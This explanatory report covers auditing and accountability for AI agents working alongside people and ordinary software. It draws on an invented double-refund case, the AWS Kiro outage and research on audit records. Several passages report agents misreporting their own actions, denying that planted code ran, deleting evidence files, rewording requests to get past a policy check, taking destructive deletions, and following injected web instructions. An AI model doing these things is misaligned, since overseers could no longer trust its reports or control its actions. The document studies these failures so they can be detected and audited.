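# Observability and accountability where people, AI agents and conventional software work together

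## The actors, the records and the questions they must answer

A computer system is observable when the people who run it can work out what it is doing from the data it emits. It is accountable when they can determine whether an action kept to the rules, and can make someone answer for it if it did not. Banks and hospitals wanted both long before artificial intelligence, and kept records of who had changed what. Both are harder to achieve now that companies let language models act on their systems as well as write text. An employee, an AI agent and a conventional billing program may all change the same customer's record, sometimes through the same login. If the record turns out wrong, someone has to find out which of them made the error and on whose authority.

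AI agents already commonly work alongside people and conventional software. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 67% of the organisations surveyed used AI agents to automate tasks and 56% had agents working with internal applications. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the survey. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, sponsored it.

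### Three kinds of actor

A person logs in with a user name issued by the firm, and the firm's systems record that name with whatever the person does. If an entry looks odd, a manager can ask the person about it.

A conventional program, such as a payroll system, follows steps that a developer fixed in advance, so an engineer who wants to know why it did something can usually read the code. Some conventional programs use a language model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes pipelines in which the developer decides when to call the model, what to give it and what to do with the output. A program that has a model summarise each complaint and then files the summary in a set place is still conventional, because the developer fixed those steps.

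An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as the program runs and carries them out through tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an employee tells an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap, so it might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again, a step that no developer wrote into the program.

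The agent also may not take the same detour tomorrow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, warns that identical-looking instructions can produce different actions. The model's output is partly random, and the material it reads varies from run to run. Reading the code therefore explains much less about an agent than about a conventional program, so the firm needs a record of the particular run.

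A language model on its own only produces output such as text. It affects other systems through tool calls, which are requests by an agent that make another system read, change or send something. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a list of available tools and their descriptions. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, for instance a refund, an invoice number and an amount. The harness passes on or refuses the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts reading as a tool call, along with writing and paying. This is sensible because an agent that misreads an invoice can then pay the wrong amount, even if the payment itself is carried out correctly.

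An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each a piece of the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sub-agent may have its own instructions, memory and credentials. An employee who types one sentence may therefore set several agents to work but see only one of them.

### Accounts, permissions and borrowed names

Software also needs accounts, and a service account is a login used by software rather than a named person. Several programs often share one. Baron found that 43% of organisations ran agents under shared or generic service accounts, 31% ran them under a human user's identity, and 36% gave agents their own identities. (Organisations could report more than one arrangement.) An agent without its own identity gets all the permissions of the account it uses, and the log records its actions under that account's name.

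The survey's best-known figure is that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell what agents did from what people did. This counts every organisation that could not make the distinction "very clearly", so it may include some that manage it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator.

An access policy sets out who may do what to which data. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two checks needed to apply one. Authentication establishes which account is making a request, and authorization decides whether that account may take the requested action. An agent can pass authentication with a valid login and still have no authority to refund a particular customer a particular amount.

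With an ordinary application, authority usually comes from whoever has logged in. With an agent, many things, including plans, retrieved documents and sub-agents, can come between the person's request and the eventual action. Surapani and colleagues therefore use the term "principals" for the people, organisations, agents and programs whose identity and authority matter to an action. Authority starts with a person or an organisation and passes from one principal to the next in a sequence called a delegation chain.

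There is no settled way to record that chain. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from humans and to link specific users to the agents that act for them. They asked industry for comments on how to tie an agent's actions "back to human authorization".

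### A refund paid twice

In this invented case, a person, an AI agent and conventional software all handle the same refund. Dana, a support clerk, asks an AI agent to settle a customer's complaint. The agent has a sub-agent read the invoice, then sends the billing program a request to refund $180. Company policy requires a person to approve refunds above $100, and Dana approves this one. That night, a scheduled job resubmits payments that appear to have failed. By the next morning, the customer has received the $180 twice.

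These facts do not prove that the nightly job was at fault, although it is the obvious explanation. The agent might have sent its request twice, or another clerk might have picked up the same complaint and refunded it by hand. The billing program might have paid the first time and then reported an error. The customer's bank statement would look much the same in each case.

### What the systems record

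Telemetry is the data that a running system emits. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, divides it into metrics, logs and traces.

A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of requests that end in an error. Metrics are useful for detecting problems across a whole service, but one extra payment of $180 would barely change them.

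A log is a timestamped message. Dana's billing program might write a line giving the time, the amount and the account that made the request, and a second line hours later. OpenTelemetry cautions that logs usually lack context, such as where the call came from. If the agent and the nightly job both use the billing service account, the two lines could be identical apart from the time.

A trace is the linked record of one task across systems, and each timed step in it is a span. A good trace of Dana's request would cover the original instruction, the reading of the invoice, the approval and the first refund, but it might well stop there. The nightly job starts on its own schedule, so its work will normally appear as a separate trace unless an engineer has connected the two.

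Firms keep telemetry mainly so that engineers can find and fix faults. They keep an audit trail, a durable record of consequential actions, so that others can check those actions later. Recording more is not always better, because the records can contain private information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical agent that is dangerous enough to need auditing but whose audit trail may hold intimate details about patients. A refund is less sensitive, but the sub-agent read a customer's invoice, so a log that copies everything the sub-agent read will include it.

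### Observable without being accountable

People often conflate observability and accountability. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto for research on software services, treats them as a single principle, to be satisfied by logged execution traces. It calls for traces that include approvals, the policies applied and a causal chain back to the human who delegated the task, all of which an ordinary debugging trace may lack.

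In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditability, auditing and accountability. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to check conduct and assign responsibility. Auditing is the work of checking conduct and assigning responsibility, by reconstructing events and comparing them with the rules. Accountability is the goal, and Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can reach it without auditability.

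Their example is an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the engineers have a trace that records when each database read happened and when the email was sent. The system is observable for their purposes, because they could probably find out why an email went out slowly or not at all.

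Suppose a policy check blocked an earlier email, the agent retried with different wording, and a person approved the second attempt, but none of this is in the trace. The engineers can see that an email went out, but they cannot determine whether it was sent properly or whether the agent evaded the check by rewording it.

Filling in the missing steps would make the email auditable, but that might not be enough. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) treat accountability as a procedure in which a forum can question an actor, judge the answer and require a correction. A log can be evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. Even if the firm's records are complete, no one has to answer for the leak if the person whose information leaked cannot identify the email in them and nobody at the firm is responsible for reviewing the complaint.

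Nian and colleagues overstate their case when they write that observability tells an operator only that something happened. OpenTelemetry lists "Why is this happening?" among the questions observability should help answer, and a decent trace often explains how a failure occurred. But the trace may not show who had permission, and it may not be enough to settle a dispute over whether somebody edited it. Nian and colleagues also require less for accountability than Shi and DiFranzo do, only that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility. A useful definition also requires someone with the standing to demand an answer.

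Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring or traces in 37, but a clear way for a person to contest an action in only one, which was a general work on contestable AI rather than a description of a running agent. One person did the main classification. The count also covers only what people publish, and a paper about a coding agent has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. It doesn't measure how many firms have a working procedure that they never wrote up.

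### What the firm has to find out

Back at Dana's firm, somebody now has to explain the extra $180. Nian and colleagues list five questions that an auditor must be able to answer, which they later turn into a formal framework. For the refund they come out roughly like this:

1. What happened? Did the billing program receive one refund request or two, from which accounts, and what did it do with each?
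2. In what context? What did the sub-agent read off the invoice, what did Dana see before approving, and did any system report a failure?
3. Did the actions comply with the rules? In particular, did the second payment have the approval that a refund above $100 needs?
4. Who was responsible, both for the payment and for the arrangement that let it through?
5. Can the firm trust the records that supply the other answers?

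The third question may be harder than it looks. Dana approved a refund of $180. If the second payment turns out to be a resubmission of the first, it is unclear whether that approval covers it, because the policy says only that a person must approve and does not mention resubmissions. The policy also does not say whether the clerk who asked for a refund may approve it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says that accountability "presupposes a definition of a breach". Without one, the firm could reconstruct the whole night to the second and still be unable to decide whether anyone had broken a rule.

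Responsibility could be traced to several places. Dana gave the instruction and the approval, the agent chose the tool call, a developer wrote the nightly job, and someone decided which accounts they would all use. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a similar scenario, also hypothetical, in which several agents cooperate on a task such as approving payments and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent worked within a limited scope and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to determine "which component or design choice caused the error". Design choices matter because a program can cause a payment but cannot answer for it, so the search has to continue to the people who built it, configured it or let it run.

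The customer also has a stake, because the firm will presumably want its $180 back. If the firm simply takes the money, the customer may reasonably ask which payment was the mistake and who decided that. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people affected by an agent they never operated need an identifier for the action and a named party to review their objection.

All of this depends on trustworthy records. The same guidance describes a hypothetical agent with broad permission to install security patches. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs. The same weakness could matter at Dana's firm even if nobody meant any harm. If the agent's account can edit the billing log, the log cannot be used to settle a dispute about what the agent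 did.

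## Why ordinary logs fail when agents join people and programs

The billing log at Dana's firm may hold too little information to explain the second payment, even if nobody can edit it. Ordinary business logs rely on three assumptions that agents make less reliable: that an account name identifies whoever acted, that a program does the same thing each time it runs, and that a person can read the entries if something goes wrong.

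### Borrowed credentials

Suppose Dana's agent works under Dana's login, and the billing log records that Dana requested a refund at 3:14 p.m. The billing program received a valid login and recorded its owner's name, so the log does not show whether Dana clicked a button or the agent sent the request while Dana was at lunch. A separate identity for the agent would remove the ambiguity, but most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had not set one up.

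A borrowed login can include permission to do things its owner would never think of doing. The best-known example is a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused it.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 *Financial Times* report that cited four people familiar with the matter. According to that summary, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and a 13-hour interruption followed. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS normally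 required it.

The newspaper reported a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told its reporters that engineers had let the AI agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied publicly that the December event was "user error", caused by a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said the event had affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

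Amazon called the claim that the second incident affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon. So it seems there was a second incident, and the dispute is about which part of the company had it.

The two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible. In its replies, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the *Financial Times* reported the broad permissions. An engineer could have held too powerful a role, and Kiro could have inherited it and then picked a drastic plan that the role did not block. The dispute is mostly about which of these to call the cause. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which should help whichever was the cause. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

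The most useful public evidence would be a record of the Kiro session that shows what the engineer asked for, what Kiro proposed, and whether it requested and received authorisation. If the engineer asked for the deletion, or read the plan and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer asked for a small repair and the settings let Kiro delete the environment without asking, the agent's choice was part of the cause, even if the role permitted it. The log of the deletion command would show which identity issued it. An outsider would need to compare the role's permissions that day with the intended ones to test the claim of misconfiguration.

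Amazon has an internal postmortem, according to the *Financial Times*, and it may cover all of this. Amazon's public statements include none of these records, and The Stack found that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public postmortem.

Testing the claim of coincidence requires a different kind of evidence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. If close to that share of engineers use it, Kiro will be involved in many outages that it did not cause. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require counting the changes made with and without agents, and how many in each group went wrong.

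### A document edited before a meeting

A separate dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report about a document that staff had prepared for a meeting on the outages. An early version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. The newspaper, which had seen both versions, reported that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

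Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial assertions. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts the newspaper's report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon says there is no such requirement.

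These outages did not involve AWS, so the edited document is not evidence about Kiro. Nor does the deletion prove concealment, since a careful editor would also remove a claim that wrongly blamed AI. But it suggests that a postmortem on the December event would be more convincing if Amazon also published the postmortem's edit history, with the reasons for any changes.

The wiki incident also shows a problem that separate agent identities would not solve. According to Amazon, an engineer acted on bad advice from the AI tool, which made no changes itself. A log of system changes could therefore correctly name the engineer and omit the tool.

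### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon argues more broadly that the December fault "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not)", or by hand. Earlier outages support this. Soper and Gillum (2021) reported in *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* that an automated program in Amazon's cloud had set off failures across the internet, affecting everything from Netflix to robot vacuums. Engadget notes that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo, and that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Both outages did far more damage than the December fault, which took down Cost Explorer in one region.

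Even when an agent does the damage, the original mistake may be ordinary. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop meant the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from AWS. A clean-up script with the wrong settings could have done the same. Grigorev blamed his over-reliance on the agent, because letting it make and execute the changes end to end had removed the safety checks.

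So Amazon's argument about the fault itself is sound. An overly broad role is dangerous whether a person, a script or an agent uses it, and limiting roles and requiring review protects a firm in all three cases.

Ordinary logs are less useful for investigating what an agent did. An engineer can trace a deletion by a script to a line of code, and a manager can question whoever typed a command, but the record of an agent's run may be the only trace of how it came to delete something. An agent improvises somewhat as a person does, but it works at a program's speed and often under someone else's login.

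### Why running it again proves little

Engineers often investigate a fault in conventional software by running the program again with the same input. If it fails in the same way, they have probably found the cause. This works much less well for agents, because their behaviour varies from run to run.

Suppose the engineers at Dana's firm give the agent the same complaint 50 times, and each time it sends a single refund request. This is weak evidence that the agent doesn't duplicate requests, because an agent that did so once in every 100 runs would still have about a 60% chance of 50 clean runs in a row. If one of the replays produced two requests, that would prove only that the agent can make this mistake, and the nightly job might still have caused the actual payment.

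The replay may not reproduce the original conditions either. The invoice may have changed since, or the supplier may have updated the model. Replays are still useful for estimating how often an agent makes some error and for testing a fix. To establish what happened on a particular night, the firm needs the inputs, tool calls and results it saved at the time. In its guidance on observability for AI systems, Microsoft recommends logging prompts and responses, the sources of retrieved material, the tools the agent called and the details it gave them, and the permissions in effect.

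### Records that do not join up

Microsoft's guidance describes a hypothetical leak in which nothing appears to fail. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page that contains an attacker's hidden instructions and passes the content back. The email agent treats this content as trusted input, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive documents to people who should not have them.

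The page loads, the agents answer each other and the emails go out without errors, so all the usual health metrics stay normal and there are no alerts. The fault is that an agent treated text from an untrusted website as an instruction, which error rates and response times don't measure.

A mail server normally logs recipients, and a check on outgoing attachments might catch the leak, so Microsoft goes too far in concluding that without a record of what each agent retrieved and where it went, there is "no way to detect the compromise or reconstruct what occurred". But from the mail log, an investigator could trace the leak only to the email agent, or to the employee whose account it used. To trace it back to the web page, the investigator has to match the email to a message between the two agents, and that message to the page request. If the systems share no identifier, the investigator may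 have to compare timestamps and guess.

Nian and colleagues describe a similar gap in the record. One agent delegates a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. The problem gets worse when several companies are involved, because each may hold only part of the trace. Copying an agent's output into a report or a ticketing system can also remove the data linking it to the run.

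Even a single, technically strong company has to search many places to find the cause of a problem. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro. A dip in availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad software release or a badly tuned alarm. The evidence for each is in a different group of logs, under a different account, and needs a different query language.

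A single missing field can break the link. In 2025 Zack Korman, a security researcher, reported a way to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant use a file's contents in an answer without the file's name appearing in the audit record. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says this undermines the audit system's credibility. A firm that searched its Copilot records for everyone who had used a confidential file could have missed someone. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August but, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, chose not to notify customers. If so, some firms may be relying on older records without knowing about the gap.

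### More entries than anyone can read

Fuller records also mean more to read. Suppose Dana's agent makes 30 tool calls per complaint and the firm handles 400 complaints a day. That adds 12,000 entries a day, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 33 hours. People will look at most of these entries only after something has gone wrong, if at all.

A problem can go unnoticed for a long time even when it is recorded. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI coding project using Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Companies usually meter this kind of use, so the charges were presumably recorded throughout.

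Automated alerts help with some of this. Microsoft suggests measuring an agent's normal activity, such as how often it calls each tool, and raising an alert when the agent departs from it. Such a baseline might well have caught runaway spending, but it would probably miss one extra refund of $180.

Another option is to have an agent read the logs. Somarouthu describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Within 14 minutes, an agent had written a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and replied with one sentence. Since 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, it is fairly unlikely to break anything. But the engineer's decision depends on the agent's summary of logs that the engineer may never open, and a wrong summary could lead the engineer to investigate the wrong fault.

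### Relying on the agent's own account

Agents normally finish a task by reporting what they did, and these reports are sometimes false. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found cases in which an agent reported completing a task, such as sending a message, redacting information or making a booking, without having made the necessary tool calls. In one test, the agent claimed to see the details of a confirmed reservation while the browser still showed a payment page, and it then took real actions on that basis.

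Agents also misreport their actions outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of agent failures and found 679, or 10.3%, in which the agent misrepresented its own actions. One user eventually discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. These percentages are shares of complaints and of misbehaviour episodes, so they don't measure how likely an agent's report is to be false. Many sessions may have had no misbehaviour.

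*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compared agents' reports with independent evidence. In module shadowing, a planted file has the same name as a software module that a program tries to load, so the program runs the planted code instead. In 74% of the trials in which the planted code ran, the agent expressed some awareness of a risk during the trial. Yet most of these trials ended without a final report that mentioned the security issue, and in some reports that did mention it, the agent falsely denied that the code had run.

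Inspecting the files afterwards was also unreliable, because some agents had deleted or overwritten the file that the planted code left behind. The researchers could work out what had happened because a separate log had kept the file system's history.

*MCAIR* (2026) studies false claims of completion and treats them as mismatches between the report and the recorded run, not as evidence of intentional deception. If the agent at Dana's firm writes "refund issued once", the firm needs to check that claim against the billing program's own record, whether or not any error was deliberate. A busy clerk might see only the agent's message and close the complaint without checking.

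### How widespread the gaps are

Nian and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. A program called Agent Audit read the projects' code without running it and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it.

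Nian and colleagues use this measure of security flaws as a proxy for auditability because they reason that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to alter a log. But a project could record every tool call or none, however many of these flaws it has. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The six projects also include research code that nobody would expect to keep a business audit trail, such as Generative Agents, which simulates characters in a small town.

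In the vendor-sponsored Cloud Security Alliance survey, most organisations agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions, but those answers reflect respondents' confidence. A better test would be to pick one of last month's agent actions at random and give the firm a day to name the person who authorised it and produce the records to prove it.

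## Deciding what the record must contain, and measuring whether it does

A firm that fails that test can do little about last month's actions, because later analysis can't recover details that no system kept. It has to decide in advance what to record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues start from the finding an auditor will have to make and work back to the records it depends on.

### The five parts of a verdict

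Nian and colleagues write an audit verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, and ν is the policy result, either "comply" or "violate". The responsible component, or chain of components, is r, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. These are the answers to the five questions about Dana's refund, and each one depends on a different property of the system:

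- Action recoverability means that the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Lifecycle coverage means that it also contains the phases around an action, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.
- Policy checkability means that someone can determine from the record whether an action kept to the rules.
- Responsibility attribution means that the record links an action back to the person or organisation that started it.
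- Evidence integrity means that nobody can quietly change the record.

A system can have four of these properties and lack the fifth. If the billing log gives the amount, the approval and everyone involved in each refund but leaves out the invoice number, the firm can check its approval rule but can't tell which complaint the money was for, so the action is not fully recoverable. If the log has every detail of successful requests but drops failed ones, a refund that went through on the second attempt looks like a clean first attempt. If clerks give their approvals in a chat window that is not connected to the log, the firm can't check the approval rule. If the sub-agent's calls carry no link to the agent that started it, the firm can't trace them back to Dana. Even a log with none of these faults is poor evidence if the agent's account can edit it.

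Some failures, however, affect more than one answer. If people can alter the record unnoticed, the other four answers are reliable only if everyone with write access is. If the record omits the amount of a refund, nobody can tell from it whether a rule about refunds above $100 applies. Missing attribution affects the other answers less, since a firm may be able to prove that someone broke a rule without knowing who.

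Nian and colleagues argue, without formal proof, that five properties are enough. For example, they place speed of detection under policy checkability and treat privacy as a constraint on how to collect evidence. They accept that future agents, such as robots, might require a sixth property.

### What one missing field does

The framework's most useful result concerns rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking such a rule requires certain fields. If any of them is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". This follows because a rule can be decided only if the relevant entries together contain every field it requires.

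To check a refund against the firm's $100 rule, a reviewer needs the amount and a reference to an approval. Suppose the billing log records only the time, amount and account. It shows a $180 refund in the afternoon and another that night, but the reviewer can't tell from the log whether either of them, or any other refund above $100, followed the rule. Adding thousands of entries a day about the agent's other tool calls would not help unless some of them contained the approvals.

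An approval field would distinguish three cases for the second payment. If the payment has its own approval, the firm kept the rule. If it shares the first payment's approval, whether the firm kept the rule depends on how it settles the open question about resubmissions. If the field is empty, either nobody approved the payment or the approval got lost.

Taken literally, the proposition is a little too strict. An $80 refund complies with the rule whether or not the log has an approval field, so a firm that only made small refunds could check the rule from the amounts alone. It makes more sense to ask which fields each kind of action needs than which the rule needs in general.

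An "undecidable" result can also be useful. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed an algorithm for checking rules, including US health privacy rules, against logs with gaps. Each time it runs, it checks as much of the policy as the log allows and outputs the part that can't be checked without more information. For the second refund, that part would be something like "compliant if a person approved this payment", so an investigator would know to look for evidence of approval.

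### Measuring the gaps

Suppose the firm adds an approval field and then reviews one day's work, in which agents and programs took 40 consequential actions. Nian and colleagues define a measure of whether each kind of evidence exists and, usually, another of how good it is. The main ones might come out like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What the shortfall prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage: share of actions that appear in the record | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | Any check of the four missing actions |
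| Record fidelity: average share of necessary details kept, among recorded actions | 24 entries keep five of five details; 12 keep two of five | 0.80 | Reconstructing the 12 thin entries |
| Phase coverage: share of phases that the record identifies | Four of five phases of one refund | 0.80 | Telling a first attempt from a retry |
| Policy decidability: share of rules that the record can settle | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | Saying whether the firm kept the other three rules |
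| Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full delegation chain | 27 of 40 | 0.675 | Tracing the other 13 actions to whoever authorised them |

Evidence integrity has a four-step scale instead of a percentage, running from no protection to digitally signed records.

Attribution completeness divides by all 40 actions, because an unrecorded action has no chain. Dividing by only the 36 recorded actions would raise the result to 0.75. Averaging the recovered length of the chains can also make the record look more complete than it is. Suppose each full chain links the billing program, the agent and a clerk. If 27 chains are complete, nine stop at the billing program and four are missing, the average recovered length is (27 × 3 + 9 × 1) ÷ 40, or 2.25 links out of three, even though about a third of the actions cannot be traced to a person. The measure counts back from the program that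 carried out the action, so an incomplete chain is always missing the person at the far end.

Phase coverage has a similar weakness, since a missing phase could contain one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore add gap burden, which measures the total length of the missing parts. Other measures, such as the time between a violation and its discovery, describe how well audits work in practice but do not affect whether a system counts as auditable.

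All these measures give every action or rule equal weight. If the four unrecorded actions were the day's only refunds above $100, coverage of 0.90 would not reassure anyone checking the refund rule. The firm should calculate the measures separately for payments, messages to customers and other kinds of action.

It is also hard to know that there were 40 actions. The log contains 36, and the firm can learn of the other four only from another source, such as its bank statement. If it took the total from the log, it would always score 1.00.

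Actions can go unrecorded even when developers have built a component for recording them. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files. Its developers had written a shared component for structured event reports, but 68 files bypassed it and wrote log messages directly. Only one of the 17 files that dealt with approvals was in the module written for them, and ZeroClaw had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. Yu searched the code for characteristic phrases, so these counts show where the logging code is, not how many actions went unrecorded. But a developer who adds a required field to the shared component will also have to remember to update the 68 files that bypass it.

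To count as auditable, a system must meet a minimum on each of the main measures, and whoever deploys it sets those minimums. Dana's firm, with coverage of 0.90, would pass if it had set the minimum at 0.90 but fail if it had set it at 0.95. A claim that a system is "auditable" therefore means little unless it includes the minimums. Nian and colleagues say the minimums probably depend on risk, regulation and the rules in question, but they give no method for choosing them.

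A low threshold can also defeat the purpose. Nian and colleagues require a definite result on every relevant rule for accountability. A firm with ten relevant rules that set its threshold for policy decidability at 0.70 could call itself auditable and still have no definite result on three of them. For refunds above $100, the sensible minimum for coverage, attribution and decidability is probably 1.00, because these refunds are few and each one matters. Lower minimums may be enough for routine lookups.

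### What one entry should contain

The undecidability result suggests a practical way to design a record. The firm lists its rules and the fields each rule needs, then makes sure that each field has a system that writes it. The refund case requires roughly the eleven fields in the table below, which also compares them with two published proposals.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) sets out seven required fields and a longer list of optional ones for recording actions that agents take on someone's behalf. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, requires every entry to include the action, the state of the system before and after it, and an "attribution tuple". The tuple consists of the chain of people and agents behind the action, the agent that chose it, the agent that sent the tool call, the tool, the authority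 in force, and the rules checked, with their results.

| Field | Dana's first refund | Mishra and Sharad | Besanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | A unique number | Required | Not listed |
| Time | 3:14 p.m. | Required | Not listed |
| Who started it | Dana | Required | Listed |
| What acted | The refund agent | Required | Listed |
| Authority | Dana's instruction on this complaint | Required, as a delegation identifier | Listed |
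| Tool and type of action | Billing program, refund | Required | Listed |
| Details | $180, invoice number, payee | Some, optional | Part of the action |
| Rule checked, version and result | Refund rule, version 1, passed | Not listed | Rule and result listed |
| Approval reference | Dana's approval and what it covered | Not listed | No separate field |
| Outcome | Paid, according to the billing program | Optional | Part of the state afterwards |
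| Earlier attempt it repeats | None | Not listed | Not listed |

If the firm recorded only the fields that Mishra and Sharad require, it would know that the agent had used the billing program for Dana, but not how much it had paid or whether the payment succeeded. This is enough for Mishra and Sharad, who want to find everything an agent did under a given delegation and do not address compliance.

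The delegation identifier is another field that nothing else can replace, as Mishra and Sharad show. Suppose two clerks each give the same agent a complaint from the same customer, and it works on both complaints at once. The log shows a mixture of lookups and payments. An investigator could divide these between the clerks by trace or by tool, and either division would fit the log. Mishra and Sharad prove that this ambiguity exists whenever a log contains at least two events and nothing in it encodes which delegation each belongs to. The identifier therefore has to be recorded when the agent acts.

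Besanson's tuple is closer to what an auditor needs. It records the agent that chose an action separately from the agent that sent the request, which matters when a sub-agent sends it. It also lists the rules that the system checked, so an auditor can tell whether the action passed a rule or the rule was never checked. Besanson has written a program that compares such entries with the declared rules without access to the model or its prompts. For the refund, the firm would still want a separate reference to the approval and some link between repeated attempts.

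*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, offers one way to provide that link. It requires every execution to refer to exactly one recorded draft. If both $180 payments referred to the same draft, the firm would know that the second was a repeat and not another clerk's new refund. The requirement as stated does not stop two executions from sharing a draft, so it would expose the double payment but not prevent it.

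The same specification allows a field to be empty when its value is unavailable, for instance when invalid credentials prevent the system from identifying the calling application. The system should still write the entry, with a standard code for why the value is missing. This is better than discarding incomplete entries, because failed or suspicious requests are the most likely to lack a field.

Sources disagree about whether to keep the agent's reasoning. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) keeps the proposed tool call and its details but deliberately omits the reasoning because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a supplier's contractual ban on logging. Some international guidance on managing agents recommends that developers log reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The reasoning might help an engineer work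 out why an agent sent a request twice, but it can't show whether the refund was approved and, like an agent's own report, it is weak evidence of what happened. It seems reasonable to treat it as optional debugging material, with tighter limits on access.

### How much to record about each action

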